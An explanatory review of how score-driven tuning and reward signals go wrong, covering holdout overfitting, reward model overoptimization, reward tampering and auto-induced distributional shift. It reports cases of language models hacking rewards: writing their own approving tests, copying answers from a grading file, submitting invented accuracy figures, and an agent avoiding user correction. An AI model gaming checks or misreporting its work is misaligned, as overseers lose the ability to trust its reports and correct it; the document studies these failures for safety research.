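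*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much the order of events matters. A contestant who knows nothing about 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels submits 1,000 random sets of guesses and receives a score for each. The best set will be right about 52.6% of the time by luck, which is the ordinary winner's excess. But the contestant can also take all the sets that scored above 50% and let them vote on each label. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance and will score about 61% on the hidden labels, though its accuracy on new labels is still 50%.

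A tuner that sets only the learning rate can't exploit a validation set nearly this well, because it adjusts one number instead of 4,000. A population of models can overfit the validation set more easily, since every copying step carries over whole sets of parameters that happened to suit the validation questions.

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets people reuse a holdout set safely. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ, the analyst gets a score with random noise added. Most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so the analyst has little to adapt to. The number of models the method can check grows exponentially with the holdout size $n$, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than $n^2$.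 *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the limit on overfitting models as the method's limitation and proposes a stricter alternative that returns only yes or no.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the previous best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, at most about 100 submissions can ever produce a new number, however many the contestant makes. With ordinary reporting, the error in the best score can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ submissions. With the Ladder it is at most of the order of

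$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.26. The protection weakens if one contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A population whose copies each kept their own record of best scores would presumably have the same problem.

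These limits all describe the worst case, and real tuning may be far from it. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed because the contestants had barely overfitted. One possible reason is that people who adopt a new model only when it is clearly better already behave much as they would under the Ladder. The margins in Xu and colleagues' system have a similar effect, but without a guarantee.

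### Settings tuned to a few random seeds

In reinforcement learning, luck also comes from the random seed, the number that determines a run's initial parameters and all its later random choices. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned agents' settings on a few seeds, then trained new agents with those settings on 10 other seeds. The table shows results for Acrobot, a task where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Lower numbers are better. DEHB is a tuning method that tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones.

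| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

With up to five seeds, DEHB scored better than random search during tuning but several times worse on new runs. Using more seeds did not help. The team argues that averaging over many seeds makes the tuning problem harder, and with 10 seeds the tuning results were worse as well. The spread between repetitions was large, and DEHB's results carried over much better on a second task, Pendulum, with one or three seeds, so the table is not a case against DEHB. It does show that a good tuning score can be a very poor predictor of performance on new runs.

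Eimer and colleagues also found that the best single runs sometimes came from unstable settings with poor typical results, as in the example with cautious and aggressive rates. They still recommend automatic tuning. On harder tasks, the tools often matched or beat hand-tuned settings that had taken far more computation to find. They advise using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both sets.

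*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how far conclusions depend on such choices. It simulates 10,000 repetitions of an experiment that looks for a single group of settings that works across several environments. Conclusions varied more between repetitions when the settings were chosen using three seeds instead of 100, and also when they were chosen using two of the six environments instead of three.

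Whether tuning to a seed matters depends on what the designers want to keep. If they need one good agent, it doesn't matter if its settings would fail on another seed, as long as the agent does well in a new evaluation. If they want to reuse the learning rate or the schedule, they have to test it on seeds they didn't use to choose it.

### Errors that need no strategy from the learner

In the two-direction example, the learner is a pair of numbers, and its score can improve only if its loss falls. The other errors in this section don't depend on the learner's behaviour either. They occur because the outer loop relies on a score that was measured too early or raised by chance. Better measurement of the same kind therefore exposes them. A longer run reveals a rate that fell too soon, and a second evaluation, new questions or new seeds reveal a winner that scored well by chance.

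The outer loop can also raise a score by changing how the model is tested. Xu and colleagues' system can adjust the evaluation temperature, which determines how randomly a model picks its words during testing and has no effect on its training. The separate runs kept this temperature fixed, so some of the group's advantage over them could come from better sampling at test time. This would help anyone who uses the model at the same temperature, but it would not mean the model had learned more.

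New seeds and longer runs do not help when the agent's own behaviour changes what the score measures. An agent that stands still in a corner will have a low prediction loss on new seeds too, and a longer run only gives it more time there. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise in the score but not the bias, so the outer loop selects the wrong learning rate more consistently.

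## Why a rising score can stop serving the goal

A performance signal usually matches the goal most closely for the kind of behaviour its designers had in mind. Training moves the agent away from that behaviour. The agent may also gain influence over the measurement and, where the score sets the learning rate, over the size of its own updates.

### Quality peaks while the score keeps rising

Many language models learn from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes such a score too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels.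 They then trained language models to raise a small reward model's score (the proxy score) and used the large one to measure true quality.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the starting policy has a quality of zero. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Quality is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far out. With $a/b = 3$, the peak is near 7.4 and the return to zero near 20. The proxy score kept rising past the peak, eventually in rough proportion to $d$.

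Suppose a rule raises the learning rate by 1% after every update that raises the proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' runs, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Assume each update adds 0.05 to $d$ at the initial rate, and proportionally more at higher rates. The table uses $a = 3$ and $b = 1$.

| Distance $d$ | True quality | Updates at a constant rate | Updates with the rule |
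|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 40 | 34 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 80 | 59 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 (the peak) | 148 | 91 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 240 | 123 |
| 20.1 | 0 | 402 | 162 |
| 25 | −5.5 | 500 | 180 |

Apart from noise, the proxy score rises after every update, so the rule never lowers the learning rate. The rate is 2.5 times its starting value when true quality peaks and 5 times when all the gains are gone. With a constant rate, engineers who check true quality by other means have 254 updates to notice the decline, but under the rule they have only 71. Other outer loops have the same problem. A bandit would favour whichever rate raised the proxy score fastest, and population-based training would copy the learner that had raised it furthest.

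*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

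Tuning other settings by the proxy score can also select a worse value. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score but improved the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model's answers won. A tuner that selected on the proxy score would have kept the weight at 0.01, despite its lower win rate.

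Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Noise in the score can't explain the fall by itself. Independent, normally distributed noise only shrinks the real gain, as it does for the winner among 20 noisy learning rates, so true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score.

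One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge. Among 100, it was a remark about tornadoes. The selected answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't always follow the average curve this closely.

### How much the learning rate matters

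The table is based on the assumption that the rule affects when the policy passes the peak but not how high the peak is. Gao and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they varied the KL penalty, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping early. But they did not test different learning rates, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

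Later experiments confirm that the learning rate affects when a model starts exploiting flaws in its reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. In most of these runs, a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by writing its own test function that approved its code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited this loophole. The onset also depended on the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Models that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

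Ten runs at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, instead of the usual $7 \times 10^{-5}$, all seem to have ended before hacking began. In such cases the team recorded the last step as the onset, which would explain why its forecasts and its comparisons between runs had an error of exactly zero at this rate. Delaying hacking can still be useful. Problem orders chosen to postpone it nearly doubled the time to onset, and just before that point the models solved slightly more problems honestly than with other orders.

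A low learning rate does not reliably prevent quality from falling as the score rises, though. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained language models of three sizes to summarize text, with a bonus for varied output in place of the usual KL penalty. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, all three soon showed this problem. At $10^{-7}$, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters were stable, but the one with 2.8 billion still failed, even at half that rate. With a KL penalty, training was stable at $10^{-6}$. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be chance.

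*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) also blames high learning rates for a speech model's habit of earning reward by cutting its sentences short. This behaviour was much less common with a schedule that raised the rate gradually and then lowered it. But the team also changed how sharply the reward distinguished between outputs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the learning rate.

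The update method can change how true performance moves as the score rises. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. When reward hacking began, the gradient grew and true accuracy collapsed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with a penalty on the size of the gradient it reached 67.8%.

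In their experiments with reward models, the gradient penalty worked best at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while the other methods worked best at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. So a higher learning rate is compatible with less hacking if something else keeps the model out of regions where the proxy score changes sharply. The team also tried a KL penalty that reset its reference point to the current policy every few hundred updates. At the same distance from the original model, this penalty gave higher true quality than the ordinary penalty did at any strength, which would not be expected from Gao and colleagues' result.

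The direction of updates may matter as well as their size. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of parameter change shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining gradients to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking.

Better data moves the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

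$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of them that is relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise that limit only from about 9 to 14.

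Designers can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same and each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance, Gao and colleagues' formula gives

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

In the example from the table, a single round covering a distance of 20.1 gains nothing, while four rounds gain 27.8, nearly four times the original peak. That is probably optimistic, but the problem does diminish from round to round in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). The drawback of retraining is that the agent can influence its own reward function, because its answers now help determine what the reward model learns next.

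### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. Reward-function tampering changes the function that computes the reward, either directly or through the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes the information that the function receives about the world. An agent that writes tornado answers for a reward model that overrates them does neither, because it exploits an error in the function without changing the function or its inputs.

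Their running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want each diamond in the collection area to add 1 to the reward and each rock to subtract 1, so they intend $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, but visiting the user's square corrects it. Other squares let the agent flip each $\theta$ between −1 and 1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended function would give −1. Painting the rocks so that a camera counted them as diamonds would instead be tampering with the function's inputs.

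Under one definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. One way to remove the incentive to change the reward function is to have the agent judge its plans by its current function, so that a later change would add no reward. How the agent responds to correction still depends on how it plans. Suppose its function rewards collecting rocks, but the user intended diamonds and can correct the function. If the agent takes into account that the correction would change its later actions, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

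### Learning processes that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn what to value while they act. In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward is 10 for a child who wants to be a banker and becomes one, but 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor and becomes one.

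If the mother is certain to recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. An unriggable process gives the same expected reward function whatever the agent does:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar R(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $\bar R(h)$ is the average reward function that the agent would infer from it. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function is a fact about the environment and the agent's actions can only help to reveal it. The career example becomes uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because it then makes no difference whom the child asks.

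A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its score on every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, while asking the father has no penalty. The child ends up with 9 as a banker after asking the mother, or 1 as a doctor after asking the father. Asking the mother is worse by 1 whichever career the child pursues, yet the child asks her because doing so guarantees the career with the higher score.

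An agent can sometimes game even an unriggable process. Suppose an agent will be rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White's victory is still rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

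When a reward model learns from human raters during training, an agent that can mislead the raters can change what the reward model learns. Keeping the reward model fixed prevents this, but the policy then moves further and further from the data the reward model was trained on.

### How an inflated score can protect itself

A learning rate that depends on measured performance gives the agent influence over its own updates, even if the reward function is fixed and out of reach. Many rules slow learning when the agent does well, as Win or Learn Fast does for a winning player. Let $q$ be the agent's true performance and $w$ the share of tests on which it uses a trick that adds $c$ to its score. The measured score and the learning rate are then

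$$s = q + cw, \qquad \eta = 0.2\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose that the designers also train the agent on checked examples that discourage the trick, and that each update removes a fraction $\eta$ of $w$:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\, w$$

With $q = 0.5$ throughout, an accurate score would give a rate of 0.1. If the agent always uses the trick and $c = 0.4$, the measured score is 0.9 and the rate is 0.02, so the first corrective update is only a fifth as strong. Use of the trick takes 19 updates to fall by half, compared with 7 under an accurate score, and 38 updates to fall by 90%, compared with 22. The relative gap narrows because the measured score drops as the agent uses the trick less, which raises the rate.

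If $c = 0.5$, the measured score is 1, so the learning rate is zero and the correction never starts. A minimum learning rate prevents this. With a minimum of 0.05, use of the trick would fall by half within 14 updates, however high the score was.

This is an argument from a simplified model, not an observed result. The agent doesn't have to intend anything or know about the learning rate, because the trick lasts longer simply by weakening the updates that would remove it. The argument also assumes that the updates discourage the trick. If the inflated score is itself the reward, the updates reinforce the trick, and the rule has the opposite effect.

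| Rule | Updates discourage the trick | Updates reinforce the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more slowly after high scores | It lasts longer | It spreads more slowly |
| Learn faster after high scores | It disappears sooner | It spreads faster |

So neither kind of rule is safe in general. A rule that responds to scores would need information about whether the current updates are correcting the agent or making it worse, and the score doesn't provide it.

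Reward inflation can weaken GRPO's updates even at a constant learning rate, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all answers to it earn the same reward. In the *SimHack* runs of Deng and colleagues, a working solution and a program that only exploited the loophole both earned 3.5. Once every answer to a problem earns 3.5, GRPO can't learn from that problem to prefer working solutions.

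### When the learner has an incentive

Everitt and colleagues' definition also helps identify when an agent would have a reason to inflate its score in order to change its own updates. The agent can cause the change, since a higher score lowers the learning rate, but the change must also increase a reward that training credits to the agent's actions. In ordinary episodic training, the learning rate changes after the episode ends and affects only later episodes, so the agent gets no credit for those effects. It may still learn to inflate its score because doing so raises its reward immediately, but the weaker updates are then a side effect.

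Training can credit an action's later effects if the return extends across many updates. The amount of credit depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. A reward 500 steps after the action counts for 0.7% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and for 61% at $\gamma = 0.999$. An outer loop that selects whole learners by their scores after many updates, as population-based training does, can also reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden.

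Even then, the agent would have reason to weaken its updates only if they would otherwise remove behaviour that earns it reward. If further learning would raise its future reward, it would gain from a higher learning rate and might do better to make its score look low.

### Shortcuts in trained language models

The argument about weakened corrections assumes that the score is inflated, and models trained on scores do find ways to inflate them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and edit files. Each job could be done honestly, but the test environment also contained shortcuts like those in common evaluation setups.

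The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but it came across a file meant for the grading software and copied the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never loaded the model it was supposed to check, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as a sensible way to save time.

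DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 learned its later skills mainly from examples, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs, far less often than R1-Zero, and the gap appears in all four groups of tasks. Because the models differ in all their later training, Thaman treats the gap as an association. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and the benchmark did not vary learning rates.

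Safer test environments cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. These environments hid files that the models didn't need, protected the grading code and checked each step.

Harder versions of the tasks had the opposite effect, although they offered the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to between 1% and 2% for the two Claude models that had shown none. The increases for those two are too small to be reliable individually, but the overall trend is clear. This trend is a problem for a rule that slows learning after high scores, because the score is most likely to be inflated on the tasks where the agent still has the most to learn.

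## Experiments in which score-based tuning taught learners to change their own test

Population-based training can make learners game a score that they would not game under ordinary training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used it to tune the learning rates of simple learners that had behaved as intended. Many of the learners began to change the data that determined their later scores, even though the reward and the loss stayed the same.

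A distributional shift is a change over time in the data a learner receives, and it is auto-induced if the learner's outputs cause it. If a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by learning what readers like or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Some auto-induced shifts are desirable, such as when a collision warning system prevents the crashes it predicts.

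### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

In supervised learning, a learner could get a perfect test score by memorising the test answers, but engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training. A recommender could similarly improve its predictions by driving away unpredictable readers. That incentive can also stay hidden if each update depends only on how well the recommender predicted the current click. The designers may not realise that this detail protects them, and a later change to the algorithm can remove the protection.

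A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or training. The team therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had described an earlier test of this kind in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

### A prediction test and a game

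In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but $y_1$ is exactly zero if the learner's last prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5.

Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an error of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent does not favor this trade, because it bases each update only on the current error.

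The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Reward now | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating. But cooperating now raises the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, cooperating instead of defecting changes the discounted return by $\gamma - 0.5$, which is positive if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The team set $\gamma$ to 0, which should make the agent defect. Cooperation therefore counts as failure in this test, because the agent gives up reward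 now to improve its later situation.

The agent can't see its previous move. Its policy is a single probability $p$ of cooperating, and REINFORCE trains it on immediate reward. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of cooperating, the average update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is always negative, so ordinary training pushes the agent toward defection. *Two concepts of an "episode"* (Carlsmith, 2023) raises the possibility that starting from a good state could reinforce whatever policy led there. In this game the effect cancels out on average, because the agent gets the extra 1 from past cooperation whichever move it makes now.

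### What population-based training changed

The learning rates started between 0.01 and 1. Copying and perturbation took place as usual after each interval of inner-loop steps. Each learner's score was its reward, or its negative loss, on the last step of the interval.

The policy-gradient agents and the ordinary predictors almost never failed without an outer loop, but often failed under population-based training with a large population. Shorter intervals also led to more failures.

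The starting conditions of the game help explain both effects. The log-odds start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so about 1.4% of agents begin by cooperating at least 90% of the time. A population of 1,000 contains about 14 such agents, while a population of 10 has a 13% chance of containing at least one. These agents tend to score well, so copying spreads their policies.

Between copying steps, the inner loop pushes the agents back toward defection. By the formula above, the probability of cooperating falls from 90% to 50% in about 27 updates at a learning rate of 1, or about 2,700 updates at a rate of 0.01. Shorter intervals between copying steps leave less time for this decline.

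### Longer time scales and correlated moves

One explanation for the failures is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer time scale than the inner loop does. With an interval of ten steps, the final reward depends on the agent's last two moves, so the score credits the policy for both.

But populations also failed when the interval was one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. Cooperation is therefore correlated with higher rewards, even though the current move does not cause them.

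They illustrate this with five agents that have no inner loop and all cooperate until one switches to defecting. After every step, the agent with the lowest reward copies the one with the highest. They work through two steps and say the cycle repeats, but the defectors disappear if the steps continue with the same payoffs.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
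| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 and still defects |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator again |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator |

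A defector scores highest only on its first step after switching. After that, it plays against its own defections and scores less than the cooperators.

The team tested the two explanations separately. To test the time scale, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Changing from constant defection to constant cooperation changes this total by

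$$\frac{T}{2} - 1$$

because each of the $T$ moves costs 0.5 and all but the last add 1 within the interval. The change is −0.5 for $T = 1$ and 4 for $T = 10$. In the experiment, agents learned to cooperate only with intervals longer than one step.

To test the correlation, the team used Q-learning without an outer loop. The Q-learning agent averages past rewards for each move and usually picks the move with the higher average, but picks at random 10% of the time. The discount factor is zero, so the averages include only immediate rewards. In three of the five runs the team presents first, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed, and the behaviour persisted when the team extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

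In the failed runs, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. The average for cooperating is −1 plus the share of cooperative moves that followed cooperation, so that share must be about 93%. The average for defecting is −0.5 plus the share of defections that followed cooperation, so that share must be about 43%. Together these shares imply that the agent cooperated 86% of the time, which is within the range the team observed. At any given moment, defecting would have given 0.5 more reward than cooperating, but its average was no higher because it so often followed an earlier defection.

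The failures depended on an artificial start, in which the team gave each agent a false memory of earning −0.5 by defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The runs therefore show that a correlation can produce cooperation in a learner with a discount of zero, but not that Q-learning often behaves this way.

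Theory also suggests that the cooperating agents had not settled on a fixed policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents whose rewards depend on both their policy and their actions. They prove that learners which estimate the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In the game test, defecting is worth 0.5 more under any fixed policy, so constant defection is the only ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the agent eventually stops choosing at random. Krueger's agents did not, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them, but it is consistent with their two averages staying almost equal.

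### A simulated news service

The team also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, the recommender chose the top article, and the reader clicked on something. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks.

Its choices changed which readers visited and what interested them. Each reader type had a loyalty $g$, and the chance that the next visitor was of that type was proportional to $e^g$. Every visit added 0.03 times the reader's interest in the top article to $g$. After 100 visits with an interest of 1, that type's weight in the draw would be about 20 times its original value. Showing a reader an article also raised that type's interest in similar articles, but more slowly.

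The experiment compared ordinary training with a population that copied parameters every ten steps, selecting on accuracy. Both conditions had 20 learners, and the team ran 20 trials of each with matched random seeds. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster. The interests changed more overall, too. After a few hundred steps, a single reader type typically made up nearly all visits.

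A more accurate recommender might shift its readers more even without a newly revealed incentive, because it shows them articles they like. The team therefore compared the shifts at equal accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, copying was associated with larger shifts in both the readers and their interests above 60% accuracy, but with smaller shifts at low accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could pursue the incentive. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. Readers are easier to predict when they are alike, so a recommender may score well because its readers have already changed.

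The simulation is crude, and the team built the shifts into it. The pattern held across the settings they tried as long as the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. The experiment is evidence that selection can enlarge such a shift, but it does not measure how much real news services change their readers.

### Moving learners between environments

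The team's remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an environment before its next evaluation. In the game, a cooperator then still loses 0.5, but the next learner in that environment gets the extra 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's score relative to its competitors, so the outer loop should no longer favour cooperation.

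Context swapping brought failures in both small tests close to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept Q-learning agents from cooperating more than half the time in every run.

In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no copying. The rotation was fast enough in principle, with 20 learners and ten steps between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the groups of readers diverge over time, so a recommender that suits one group may be wrong for the next. A real service would also have trouble finding groups of readers that don't influence each other.

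### Was the learning rate responsible?

These experiments don't show that adjusting the learning rate alone can make learners change their own data. In the two small tests, population-based training copied parameters along with learning rates, so it could spread cooperative policies directly. The REINFORCE outer loop also changed the policy. The news simulation used just the copying step, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, so its results are evidence only about selecting parameters.

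The learning rate could still plausibly matter. A low rate preserves existing cooperation, as the difference between 27 and 2,700 updates shows, and chance can also create cooperation. If an agent defects after an earlier defection, its reward is −0.5, so REINFORCE makes defection less likely. A lucky series of such updates could raise the probability of cooperating, and an outer loop that lowered the rate after good scores could then help keep that probability high. The average update would still favour defection, so only an experiment can show how often this would happen.

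A suitable experiment would run the game test with four groups, all with the same starting policies and learning rates.

| Group | Does the score select parameters? | Does the score adjust the learning rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No |
| Copying only | Yes | No |
| Rate tuning only | No | Yes |
| Full population-based training | Yes | Yes |

If the group that used only rate tuning cooperated more than the ordinary group, copying parameters would not be necessary. Starting every agent at 10% cooperation would then show whether tuning can create cooperation or only preserve it. Another group could change its learning rates at random, but just as often, to rule out an effect of the changes themselves.

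The prediction test would need one more control, because a high learning rate makes predictions noisier. Suppose each update moves the prediction for $y_2$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the latest value, and $y_2$ is normally distributed with variance 1. The prediction then exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time at $\eta = 1$, compared with 1.5% at $\eta = 0.1$. An outer loop that raised the rate for some other reason would therefore increase the apparent failures. Running the same learners at constant rates would show how often predictions exceed 0.5 from noise alone.

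The amount of selection also matters. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games, after which an outer loop keeps the one that did best in the final game. This gives some advantage to agents that sacrifice early games to do better in the last one. But Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. The small tests partly support this, since cooperation spread less when populations were small or copying was rare.

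### Later work with language models

Later experiments with language models have studied related incentives without tuning the learning rate. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, the language model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. The training software sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how well its move did against the moves in the other answers. Defecting answers always scored higher than cooperating ones in the same group, so training reinforced defection, even though answers in an all-cooperating group would have scored higher than those in an all-defecting group.

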